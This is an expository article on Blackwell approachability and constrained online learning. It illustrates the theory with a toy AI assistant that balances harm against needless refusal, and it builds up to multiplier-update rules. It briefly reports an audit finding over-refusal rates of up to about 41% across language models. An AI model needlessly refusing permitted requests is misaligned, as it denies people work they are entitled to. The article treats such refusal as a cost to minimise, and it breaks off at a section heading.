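# Guaranteeing Several Safety Constraints at Once with Blackwell Approachability

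## Repeated decisions with several costs

Blackwell approachability is a topic in game theory about a decision maker who repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, incurs several different costs each time, and knows nothing in advance about how the other side will behave. The theory describes which long-run average costs the decision maker can guarantee. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, whose 1956 paper *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* extended the theory of two-player zero-sum games from payoffs that are single numbers to payoffs that are lists of numbers.

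In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. When payoffs are single numbers, John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that each player has a randomised strategy that guarantees a fixed amount, called the value of the game. Neither player could guarantee more, even by learning the other's randomised strategy beforehand. When payoffs are lists of numbers, outcomes can't always be ranked, since a round with costs (3, 1) is neither better nor worse than one with costs (1, 3). Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, explain that Blackwell instead asked whether the player can guarantee that the payoff lands in a chosen set.

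### Rounds and vector payoffs

In each round of the game, the learner (the usual word for the decision maker) chooses an action, the adversary chooses one too, and the learner then observes the result. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) calls the adversary "Nature". The name fits because the adversary doesn't have to be malicious, and could be the weather or a stream of users.

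Either side may randomise by choosing a mixed action, which is a list of probabilities, one for each available action, and drawing that round's action from it. The two sides' choices together produce a vector payoff, which is a list of numbers, one for each objective or constraint. All the numbers here are costs, so smaller is better.

The example used throughout is small and does not describe a real system. An AI assistant can answer a request or refuse it. The request is either hostile or harmless, and the assistant cannot tell which. Answering a hostile request counts as one unit of harm, and refusing a harmless one counts as one unit of needless refusal.

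| | Hostile request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Assistant refuses | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The assistant answers with probability $p$, and the adversary makes the request hostile with probability $q$. The expected harm in a round is $pq$, and the expected needless refusal is $(1-p)(1-q)$. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.1$, the expected vector payoff is (0.07, 0.27).

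Real assistants do better than this because they read the request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 language models, measured the two errors separately, and found almost no correlation between them across models ($r = -0.032$). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models kept harmful compliance near zero. The toy game covers only requests that look the same, so changing $p$ lowers one cost and raises the other, and a plot of different settings would show a clear trade-off. The comparison across models cannot rule out such a trade-off within each model, but it suggests that much of the difference between models lies in how well they tell requests apart.

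### Target sets

What matters over a long run is the average payoff, the sum of the vector payoffs so far divided by the number of rounds:

$$\bar{\ell}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, q_t).$$

Here $\ell(p_t, q_t)$ is the expected vector payoff in round $t$. The actual costs also depend on the random draws, but over many rounds their average ends up close to the average of the expected payoffs.

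The target set contains the average payoffs that meet all the constraints. If an operator will tolerate average harm of at most 0.2 and average needless refusal of at most 0.3, the target set is every pair $(h, r)$ with $h \le 0.2$ and $r \le 0.3$. An average payoff of (0.5, 0.3) is at distance 0.3 from this set. A target set is approachable if the learner has a strategy that drives the distance between the average payoff and the set to zero, whatever the adversary does.

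The theory mostly deals with convex sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of the operator's set. This matters because the average of two outcomes lies on the line between them. The set of pairs in which at least one cost is zero is not convex. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but an assistant that alternates between those outcomes has an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the set even though every round was inside it.

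The simplest convex sets are half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is the set of points $z$ with $\langle w, z\rangle \le c$, where $\langle w, z\rangle$ is the sum of the costs weighted by $w$. A limit on harm alone is a half-space, and so is a limit on needless refusal alone. The operator's set is the overlap of the two. Half-spaces are easy to handle because they turn the vector game back into an ordinary one, as *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* (Kroer, 2020) shows. The weighted sum is a single number, and the minimax theorem determines whether the learner can keep it at or below $c$.

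In the running example, both one-sided problems have trivial solutions, but the solutions are opposite strategies. An assistant that always refuses ($p = 0$) causes no harm against any adversary, and one that always answers ($p = 1$) never refuses needlessly.

### Adversaries and regret

An oblivious adversary fixes all its choices before the first round, as when the test prompts come from a fixed file. An adaptive adversary chooses as the game goes along and may react to everything the learner has done, like a person who reads each refusal and rewords the request. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ of all the learner's actions up to that point. The adversary is oblivious if this loss does not depend on the first $t-1$ actions.

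*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses a definition in which an adaptive adversary can respond to the learner's past random draws but not to the current one. If the learner never randomises, the distinction between adaptive and oblivious adversaries disappears, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out all its moves beforehand.

This is also why randomising helps. If the assistant is deterministic, the adversary can send a hostile request whenever the assistant will answer and a harmless one whenever it will refuse. Every round then adds a full unit of one cost or the other, so the two average costs add up to 1 and at least one of them is 0.5 or higher.

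Much of the machinery for meeting constraints comes from a neighbouring theory that deals with a single cost and compares the learner with hindsight. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Suppose that 30 of 100 requests are hostile, and count either kind of error as a loss of 1. Always answering would have led to a loss of 30, and always refusing to a loss of 70. An assistant that made 42 errors therefore has a regret of 12. A "no-regret" algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, typically like $\sqrt{T}$, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. James Hannan published the first such algorithm in 1956, and Abernethy and colleagues recount that Blackwell pointed out in the same year that his own theorem yields one with essentially the same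 guarantee. Later work connected both no-regret learning and approachability to calibrated forecasting, which means stating probabilities that match observed frequencies.

Regret is a relative measure, though. In this example, the assistant that always answers has zero regret despite letting through all 30 hostile requests. Small regret doesn't limit harm unless some fixed choice also keeps harm low. The comparison is also hard to interpret against an adaptive adversary, because the formula replaces the learner's actions but keeps the adversary's reactions to the original ones. Arora and colleagues object that no learner could ever be in that situation.

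### Why fixed weights do not enforce separate limits

Regret minimisation handles one cost, so one way to handle several is to add them together with fixed weights and minimise the total. Engineers often train neural networks this way. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

Part of the trouble is that a ceiling on a weighted total allows a whole half-space of cost pairs, which is larger than the overlap of the two half-spaces allowed by separate ceilings. With equal weights, a total of 0.5 allows the pair (0.2, 0.3) that the operator wanted, but it also allows (0.5, 0).

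Choosing cleverer weights does not rescue the idea. Suppose that the assistant knows that exactly a fifth of requests are hostile, so $q = 0.2$ in every round, and the limits are 0.18 for harm and 0.2 for needless refusal. Any $p$ between 0.75 and 0.9 meets both. Now put a weight $w$ on harm and minimise

$$w \cdot 0.2\,p + 0.8\,(1-p).$$

This total is linear in $p$, so it always has a minimum at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. If $w$ is below 4, minimising the total means answering everything, which puts harm at 0.2, over its limit. If $w$ is above 4, it means refusing everything, which puts needless refusal at 0.8. At $w = 4$, the total is 0.8 for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so minimising it does not favour the good values of $p$ over the others.

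*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the same point for Markov decision processes, in which actions also affect the next situation. The solution to a constrained problem may have to randomise, but even with the ideal weights, some policy that never randomises scores as well on the weighted total as the randomised solution. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy, but Bob could exploit any strategy except the uniform one if he were free to change his own.

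Ramirez and colleagues grant that fixed weights work in convex problems. With the correct weights, the constrained optimum minimises the weighted total, and it is the only minimiser if the objective is strictly convex (curved everywhere, with no straight stretches). The assistant's costs are linear, which is why the tie arose. In non-convex problems, the constrained optimum may not minimise the weighted total for any choice of weights. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit strictly between 0 and 1. Every weighted sum of the two has its minimum at an endpoint, but $x = \pi/2$ breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ stays further below it than necessary and makes $\cos x$ as large as possible.

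Another complaint about weights is practical. A weight sets how much of one quantity is traded for another, and only indirectly determines the level that a constraint ends up at. When Ramirez and colleagues searched for a weight that would make a network 50% sparse (half of its parameters zero), they needed seven full training runs. They also warn that with weights, a language model required to produce no unsafe responses may end up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, a trade that nobody specified. They do not object to using weights for soft preferences.

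The assistant's two options tie when the weight is $(1-q)/q$, which is 4 when $q = 0.2$ but 1 when $q = 0.5$. Unlike fixed training data, an adversary can change $q$ every round, so no fixed weight stays right. Many constrained algorithms therefore adjust the weights during play. These adjustable weights are called multipliers.

### Two ways to count violations

Separate limits still leave open how to score a learner that breaks one in some rounds and stays well under it in others. Write $g_t$ for the cost in round $t$ minus its limit, so that a positive number is a violation. The cumulative violation is $\sum_t g_t$, in which safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones. The positive violation is $\sum_t [g_t]_+$, where $[g_t]_+$ equals $g_t$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. With a limit of 0.2 on expected harm, four rounds might go like this:

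| Round | Expected harm | Excess $g_t$ | Cumulative violation so far | Positive violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

After these four rounds, the learner's average harm is exactly 0.2 and its cumulative violation is zero, but its positive violation is 0.4. If the pattern repeats for $T$ rounds, the cumulative violation returns to zero every fourth round, while the positive violation grows as $0.1\,T$.

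Actual algorithms behave this way too. In *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, Yuan and Lamperski (2018) ran an earlier method, designed to control the plain sum, on a toy problem, and it oscillated around the constraint boundary. Their own method, which penalises only the excesses, followed the boundary closely. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that the positive measure matters because, under it, a learner cannot make up for large early violations by playing very safely afterwards.

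The papers use these names inconsistently. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, use "cumulative constraint violation" for the version without cancellation. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses the same term for the version with cancellation and calls the other one "hard".

When the learner randomises, positive violation depends on whether it is computed from expected or realised harm. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and expected harm is exactly 0.2 in every round. The positive violation is then zero if computed from expected harm. If computed from realised harm, it grows by about 0.16 per round, because a fifth of the rounds have harm 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.8, and the safe rounds don't offset that excess. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*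 (2026) computes the measure from the mixed action because otherwise even optimal play would have a violation that grows linearly with time. A bound on positive violation therefore usually limits the risk that the learner takes in each round, but harm in an individual round can still exceed the limit.

For limits like the operator's, approachability means that each cumulative violation, divided by the number of rounds, does not stay above zero in the long run. Suppose the assistant has the same limit $\varepsilon$ on both average harm and average needless refusal. Always refusing fails if every request is harmless, and always answering fails if every request is hostile. How small can $\varepsilon$ be if the assistant must meet both limits in the long run, whatever the adversary does with $q$?

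## Blackwell's theorem and the strategy behind it

An assistant that answers every request with the same probability $p$ cannot guarantee a limit below 1/2 on both average harm and average needless refusal. Its average harm is $p$ if every request is hostile, its average needless refusal is $1-p$ if every request is harmless, and either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least 1/2. Setting $p = 1/2$ guarantees a limit of 1/2 on both.

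The assistant could do better if it knew $q$ before each round. Raising $p$ increases harm and reduces needless refusal, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at $p = 1-q$, where both equal $q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/4 and reaches 1/4 at $q = 1/2$. No strategy can guarantee that both averages stay below 1/4, because they add up to 1/2 if the adversary plays $q = 1/2$ in every round. Blackwell's theorem implies that the assistant can bring both averages down to 1/4 in the long run even without knowing $q$.

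### Moving first and moving second

Abernethy and colleagues define three conditions that a target set $S$ may meet:

- $S$ is satisfiable if the learner has a single mixed action that puts the payoff in $S$ against every mixed action of the adversary.
- $S$ is response-satisfiable if, for each mixed action of the adversary, the learner has a reply that puts the payoff in $S$.
- $S$ is half-space-satisfiable if every half-space that contains $S$ is satisfiable.

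If both of the assistant's costs have the same limit $\varepsilon$, the target set is satisfiable when $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2 and response-satisfiable when $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/4.

If payoffs are single numbers and the target is "at most $c$", the first two conditions are equivalent. This is a restatement of the minimax theorem, by which moving second gives no advantage. The equivalence can fail for vector payoffs, and Abernethy and colleagues give a small counterexample. The learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the adversary picks a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the pair $(x, y)$. The target set is the diagonal $x = y$. A learner who knows $y$ can match it, but no single $x$ equals every possible $y$, so the diagonal is response-satisfiable but not satisfiable.

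*Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (Telgarsky, 2011) traces the failure to a hidden third choice, the direction in which a payoff misses a closed convex set. In a single round, the adversary in effect chooses this direction along with its own move. If the learner plays $x = 0.5$, the adversary can push the payoff off the diagonal to one side with $y = 0.9$ or to the other with $y = 0.1$. Over many rounds, however, only the average payoff has to be near the set. Misses on opposite sides cancel in the average, which can miss in only one direction at a time.

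In the diagonal game, the learner can exploit this by copying the adversary's previous number. The middle terms then cancel, so the average of the $x$'s differs from the average of the $y$'s by $(x_1 - y_T)/T$, which is at most $1/T$ in absolute value.

Copying is not a general solution, though. Suppose the assistant responds to the previous round's $q$ by playing $p_t = 1 - q_{t-1}$. If the adversary alternates between $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, then from the second round on the assistant refuses every harmless request and answers every hostile one, and both averages go to 1/2.

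### The theorem

Suppose that $S$ is convex and closed (it includes its boundary), and that the expected payoff is linear in each side's mixed action, as in any game with finitely many actions. Then, by Blackwell's theorem, $S$ is approachable if and only if it is half-space-satisfiable, which is equivalent to being response-satisfiable. Abernethy and colleagues describe the half-space version as Blackwell's main theorem and the response version as essentially one of his corollaries. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, drawn from a doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, also credits the response version to Blackwell's 1956 paper.

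The response condition is usually easier to check, as the calculation with $q(1-q)$ illustrates, but the strategy comes from the half-space condition.

The proof that they are equivalent, as Abernethy and colleagues present it, uses the ordinary minimax theorem in one direction and a separating boundary in the other.

Suppose first that $S$ is response-satisfiable, and let $\langle w, z\rangle \le c$ be any half-space that contains it. Consider the zero-sum game in which the learner tries to minimize the weighted sum $\langle w, \ell(p,q)\rangle$. For each $q$, the learner has a reply $p$ with $\ell(p,q) \in S$, so it can keep the weighted sum at or below $c$ when it moves second. By the minimax theorem, it can also do so when it moves first. This means that a single $p$ works against every $q$, so the half-space is satisfiable.

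Suppose that $S$ is not response-satisfiable. Then for some $q_0$, the set $U$ of payoffs that the learner can reach against $q_0$ does not intersect $S$. Both sets are closed and convex, and $U$ is bounded, so a hyperplane strictly separates them. The half-space on the $S$ side contains all of $S$ and none of $U$, so no $p$ satisfies this half-space against $q_0$.

The same $q_0$ shows why the condition is necessary for approachability. As Katz points out, the adversary can repeat $q_0$ forever. The expected payoffs are then all in $U$, so their average is also in $U$, at a fixed positive distance from $S$.

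### The projection strategy

What remains is to show that a learner can approach any half-space-satisfiable set, and Blackwell did this by constructing a strategy. In each round, in the version set out by Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, the learner does the following:

1. Compute the average payoff so far, $\bar{\ell}_t$.
2. Find the point $\pi_t$ of $S$ that is closest to it. This step is the projection onto $S$.
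3. If the average is already in $S$, play anything.
4. Otherwise take the direction of the error, $\bar{\ell}_t - \pi_t$, and consider the half-space whose boundary passes through $\pi_t$ at right angles to that direction, on the side away from the average.
5. Play a mixed action that keeps the payoff in this half-space whatever the adversary does.

Step 5 is possible because the half-space contains $S$. If some point of $S$ lay outside the half-space, then by convexity $S$ would also contain the line segment from $\pi_t$ to that point. Points on the segment just past $\pi_t$ would be closer to the average than $\pi_t$ is, which contradicts step 2.

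In each round, the learner only has to be safe in one direction, the one in which the average currently violates the constraints. It never has to predict the adversary, and it doesn't have to meet all the constraints in the coming round, which may be impossible. The next section derives some other ways of choosing the direction from regret minimisation.

### How fast the average approaches the set

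Let $d_t$ be the distance from the average to $S$ after $t$ rounds, and write $\ell_{t+1}$ for the next payoff. The new average is $(t\,\bar{\ell}_t + \ell_{t+1})/(t+1)$. Its distance to $S$ is at most its distance to the old projection $\pi_t$, so expanding the square gives

$$d_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; \frac{t^2 d_t^2 \;+\; 2t\,\langle \bar{\ell}_t - \pi_t,\ \ell_{t+1} - \pi_t\rangle \;+\; \|\ell_{t+1} - \pi_t\|^2}{(t+1)^2}.$$

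Everything depends on the middle term. Step 5 keeps $\ell_{t+1}$ on the far side of the boundary from the average, so the middle term is zero or negative, whatever the adversary did. Let $B$ be a bound on the distance between any payoff and any of the projections. Then

$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 d_t^2 + B^2.$$

The quantity $t^2 d_t^2$ therefore grows by at most $B^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds it is at most $T B^2$, and dividing by $T^2$ and taking the square root gives

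$$d_T \;\le\; \frac{B}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Geometrically, $t\,d_t$ is the length of the accumulated error. Each round adds a step that is at right angles to this error or points back against it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the accumulated error after $T$ steps has length at most $B\sqrt{T}$, so the average error is at most $B/\sqrt{T}$. *Approachability in Two-Player Games* applies the same recursion to payoffs and targets inside a ball of radius 1, where no two points are more than 2 apart, and gets the bound $2/\sqrt{t}$.

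The bound holds against an adaptive adversary, even one that sees $p$ before choosing $q$, because step 5 protects against every $q$. The bound doesn't involve comparing the choices made with other choices, so it also avoids the difficulty with using regret against such adversaries.

The payoffs so far have been expected values. With realised costs, the middle term is zero or negative only on average over the learner's random draw, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Perchet (2013) shows in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* that if no payoff vector is longer than 1, as in the assistant's game, the chance that the distance reaches $\eta$ at any time from round $n$ onwards is at most $8/(\eta^2 n)$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $n = 80{,}000$, this chance is at most 1%.

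The learner computes the average from its own realised payoffs and does not need to observe the adversary's moves. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) notes that this was Blackwell's own assumption. It is still demanding in practice, because the assistant would have to find out after each round whether it had caused harm or refused needlessly, and needless refusals are hard to observe if nobody reviews refused requests.

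*Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) describes $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the optimal rate. Some games, such as the diagonal game, allow faster convergence, but the assistant's game with realised costs does not. Suppose each request is hostile with probability 1/2. Then the assistant makes an error with probability 1/2 in every round, however it behaves, and the number of errors after $T$ rounds has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$. About one time in six, the total is at least one standard deviation above $T/2$, in which case at least one of the two average costs exceeds 1/4 by at least $1/(4\sqrt{T})$.

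### The assistant's rule

Set the limit on both costs to 1/4. Projecting onto this target set just means cutting each average that is over 1/4 back to 1/4. Let $\lambda_1$ be the excess of average harm over 1/4 and $\lambda_2$ the excess of average needless refusal, with an excess of zero for any cost that is within its limit. The error is then the vector $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$, and the assistant needs a $p$ for which

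$$\lambda_1\, pq + \lambda_2\,(1-p)(1-q) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4} \qquad \text{for every } q.$$

The left side is linear in $q$, so the worst case is at one of the ends. It equals $\lambda_1 p$ when every request is hostile and $\lambda_2(1-p)$ when every request is harmless. The best choice is to make these equal, which gives

$$p = \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

The weighted cost is now $\lambda_1\lambda_2/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$ for every $q$. This is within the allowance if $4\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^2$, which is always true because it rearranges to $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2 \ge 0$. The two sides are equal when the two excesses are equal, which is another way to see that 1/4 is the smallest possible limit.

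Suppose that after 100 rounds average harm is 0.35 and average needless refusal is 0.30. These exceed their limits by 0.10 and 0.05, so the assistant answers the next request with probability $0.05/0.15 = 1/3$. The weighted cost is $0.10 \times 1/3 \approx 0.033$ if that request is hostile and $0.05 \times 2/3 \approx 0.033$ if it is harmless, both below the allowance of 0.0375. Either way, the distance to the target set, calculated from expected costs, falls from 0.112 to 0.110.

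| Average harm | Average needless refusal | Excesses | Probability of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 and 0.05 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 and 0.10 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 and 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 and 0 | any |

The excesses act as multipliers. Unlike the assistant with fixed weights and a known $q$, this one minimises the weighted total for the worst possible $q$, so it randomises when both costs are over their limits.

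For this game, $B$ is $\sqrt{17}/4$, or about 1.03, which is the distance from the payoff (1, 0) to the point (0, 1/4). The bound guarantees that the average of the expected costs is within 0.01 of the target set after 10,625 rounds. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The rule only brings the average into the set. In the example, a hostile request causes expected harm of 1/3 in that round, which is over the limit. If every request is hostile, the assistant could refuse them all and cause no harm, but the rule lets it answer about a quarter of them, because it allows any action once the average is inside the set. Achieving lower losses against a mild adversary takes a different method, which belongs with the discussion of drifting environments.

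### Limits that no strategy can meet together

The assistant can keep either cost at zero, but not both. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, prove the general point with a simpler game in which the adversary has no influence. The learner has two actions, and each cost is the probability of playing one of them. The learner can keep either cost at zero by always playing the other action. But the two costs add up to 1 in every round, so at least one of their averages is 1/2 or more.

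Checking the constraints one at a time is therefore not enough. The whole target set has to pass the test, and for the assistant the test comes down to a short formula. With a limit $a$ on harm and a limit $b$ on needless refusal, the assistant needs $p \le a/q$ and $p \ge 1 - b/(1-q)$. A suitable $p$ exists for every $q$ if

$$\frac{a}{q} + \frac{b}{1-q} \ge 1 \quad\text{for all } q \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

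The smallest value of the left side is $(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b})^2$, so the two limits are jointly feasible exactly when $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b} \ge 1$.

The operator's limits of 0.2 on harm and 0.3 on needless refusal fail the test, since $\sqrt{0.2}+\sqrt{0.3}$ is about 0.995, which is less than 1. If the adversary keeps $q$ at 0.45, the assistant has to answer with probability at most 0.444 to respect the first limit and at least 0.455 to respect the second. Raising the limit on needless refusal to 0.306 would make the pair approachable.

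The guarantee therefore requires the limits to be jointly feasible. Given the table of payoffs, the theorem provides a way to test this, but no algorithm can make infeasible limits feasible. If the limits are too tight, the projection strategy can encounter a direction in which no action is safe. For example, with a limit of 0.2 on each cost and equal excesses $\lambda$, the assistant's lowest possible weighted cost is $0.5\lambda$, which exceeds the allowance of $0.4\lambda$.

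### Excludable sets and targets that are not convex

A set is excludable if the adversary has a strategy that keeps the average payoff at least some fixed distance from it in the long run. The set defined by a common limit of 0.2 is excludable, because an adversary that always plays $q = 1/2$ keeps at least one average at 1/4 or higher. Blackwell proved that every closed convex set is either approachable by the learner or excludable by the adversary, as *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* records.

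Without convexity this dichotomy fails, and Telgarsky notes that Blackwell had an example of a set that is neither approachable nor excludable. Two weaker versions still hold. Vieille's *Weak Approachability* (1992) proves that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable, where "weakly" means that a player may tailor its strategy to a number of rounds known in advance. Telgarsky proves that, in games where the minimax theorem applies to every weighted sum of the payoffs, every set is either approachable or "avoidable". The adversary can repeatedly push the average payoff away from an avoidable set, but may not be able to keep the average away.

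The response condition also stops being sufficient. Telgarsky's example uses a game with the same payoffs as the assistant's. The target is the set of all pairs in which one cost is zero and the other is at least 1/2. Nobody would want this target, but it is response-satisfiable, because answering everything gives $(q, 0)$ if $q$ is at least 1/2, and refusing everything gives $(0, 1-q)$ otherwise. But the adversary can keep the two averages equal. Expected harm minus expected needless refusal in a round is $p + q - 1$, so if the adversary plays $q_t = 1 - p_{t-1}$, the differences cancel from one round to the next, as they did for the learner who copied in the diagonal game. Every pair with equal costs is at least 0.35 away from the target.

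*Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) explains that the condition is still necessary for approaching any closed set, and is sufficient for approaching the set's convex hull, which is the set together with all the averages of its points. In this example, the hull contains every pair of costs whose sum is between 1/2 and 1.

Blackwell used the projection strategy to give a sufficient condition for approaching a closed set of any shape. The set is a B-set if, from every point outside it, step 5 is possible at one of the nearest points in the set. The recursion on squared distance then holds unchanged, because convexity was needed only to guarantee that step. *Approachability with Constraints* (2017) reports that Hou in 1971 and Spinat in 2002 proved the converse, that every approachable set contains a B-set. A closed set is therefore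 approachable exactly when it contains a B-set.

This settles which sets are approachable, but it is harder to use than the convex theorem because the learner has to find the B-set. Telgarsky describes a target made of two pieces, one intact and the other with a small gap. A learner that projects onto the whole target may settle on the piece with the gap, and the adversary can wait as long as it likes before pushing the average out of the target. To prevent this, the learner has to know about the gap and avoid that piece, and Telgarsky sees no tractable way to detect such defects in general.

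## Using regret minimisation to enforce many constraints

In each round, the projection strategy picks a direction in which the average payoff must improve, then finds a mixed action that is safe in that direction. Only the choice of direction depends on earlier rounds. Abernethy and colleagues showed that any no-regret algorithm can make this choice, and that its average regret then bounds the average payoff's distance to the target set. They report that many had considered approachability strictly more powerful than regret minimisation.

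### Distance as a maximum over directions

Separate limits are the easiest case. Subtract each limit from its cost, so that the payoff becomes a list of excesses. With a limit of 1/4 on both of the assistant's costs, the excesses are

$$g(p,q) = \left(pq - \tfrac14,\ (1-p)(1-q) - \tfrac14\right).$$

The target set now consists of all pairs with no positive entry. It is a convex cone, which means that adding two of its members, or multiplying one by a non-negative number, gives another member. The polar cone of a convex cone $C$ is

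$$C^\circ = \{\theta : \langle \theta, z\rangle \le 0 \ \text{ for all } z \in C\}.$$

Each $\theta$ in the polar cone defines a half-space, $\langle\theta,z\rangle \le 0$, that contains all of $C$. When each constraint has its own limit, the polar cone consists of the vectors with no negative entries.

The distance from a point $x$ to $C$ is the largest amount by which $x$ violates any of these half-spaces, if the directions have length at most 1:

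$$\text{dist}(x, C) = \max_{\theta \in C^\circ,\ \|\theta\| \le 1} \langle \theta, x\rangle.$$

To see why, let $\pi$ be the point of $C$ closest to $x$. Since $\langle\theta,\pi\rangle \le 0$, the weighted sum $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is at most $\langle\theta, x-\pi\rangle$, which is at most $\|x-\pi\|$. The direction of the error $x - \pi$ attains this last bound, because the error is in the polar cone and perpendicular to $\pi$. For average excesses of 0.10 and 0.05, the best direction is about (0.894, 0.447), and the weighted sum is 0.112, the same distance found earlier by projecting.

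### Letting a no-regret algorithm choose the direction

The reduction of Abernethy and colleagues replaces the projection with a no-regret algorithm whose available choices are the directions in $C^\circ$ of length at most 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm outputs a direction $\theta_t$.
2. The learner plays a mixed action $p_t$ with $\langle\theta_t, g(p_t,q)\rangle \le 0$ for every $q$.
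3. The adversary moves, and the learner observes the payoff $g_t$.
4. The algorithm receives the loss $-\langle\theta, g_t\rangle$ for each direction $\theta$.

Directions in which the payoff was bad therefore have low losses, and the algorithm shifts towards them. The regret compares its choices with the best fixed direction in hindsight, and the distance formula turns that comparison into a bound:

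$$T\cdot\text{dist}(\bar g_T, C) = \max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T \langle\theta, g_t\rangle = \sum_{t=1}^T\langle\theta_t,g_t\rangle + \text{Regret}_T \le \text{Regret}_T.$$

The inequality holds because step 2 makes every term $\langle\theta_t,g_t\rangle$ zero or negative. Dividing by $T$ shows that the distance is at most the average regret.

Step 2 is possible in every round only if the target set passes Blackwell's half-space test. However, Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that $k$ unsafe actions multiply the projection strategy's bound by at most $\sqrt{1+2k}$, so an occasional one does limited damage.

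One suitable algorithm is online gradient descent, which Zinkevich analysed in 2003. It moves $\theta_t$ a small step in the direction of $g_t$, then projects the result back onto the set of allowed directions. Its regret is at most $DG\sqrt{T}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed directions and $G$ is the length of the longest payoff vector. The distance from the average payoff to the target set therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, as it does under Blackwell's own strategy.

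### The direction as a list of multipliers

For separate limits, each direction is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each constraint. These are the multipliers, and gradient descent updates them by the rule

$$\lambda_{t+1} = [\lambda_t + \eta\, g_t]_+,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative entries with zero. If the list becomes longer than 1, the algorithm also scales it back. A violated constraint gains weight, and a constraint with room to spare loses it.

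As in the previous section, the assistant's safe reply is to answer with probability $\lambda_2/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, where $\lambda_1$ is the multiplier on harm and $\lambda_2$ is the multiplier on needless refusal. Suppose both multipliers start at 0.2, $\eta = 0.2$, and two hostile requests arrive, followed by a harmless one.

| Round | Multipliers (harm, refusal) | Probability of answering | Request | Excesses (harm, refusal) | Weighted sum of excesses |
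|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.500 | hostile | +0.250, −0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250, 0.150 | 0.375 | hostile | +0.125, −0.250 | −0.006 |
| 3 | 0.275, 0.100 | 0.267 | harmless | −0.250, +0.483 | −0.020 |
| 4 | 0.225, 0.197 | 0.466 | | | |

The hostile requests make the assistant more cautious, and the needless refusal in round 3 reverses most of that change. Over the three rounds, the excesses add up to 0.125 for harm and −0.017 for needless refusal, so the average is $0.125/3 \approx 0.042$ from the target set. The best fixed direction puts all its weight on harm and scores 0.125, while the multipliers scored −0.027. The regret is therefore 0.152, or 0.051 per round, which is more than the distance of 0.042, as the proof requires.

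This rule treats a long safe spell differently than the projection strategy does. Suppose the assistant has just refused 100 hostile requests in a row. Both of its average costs are zero, and the projection strategy would let it answer the next 33 hostile requests while keeping average harm under 1/4. Under this rule, the multipliers can't fall below zero, so the safe spell doesn't build up a similar allowance for later harm. After the assistant answers one hostile request, the harm multiplier is positive and the refusal multiplier is still zero, so it refuses the next one.

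### From approachability back to regret

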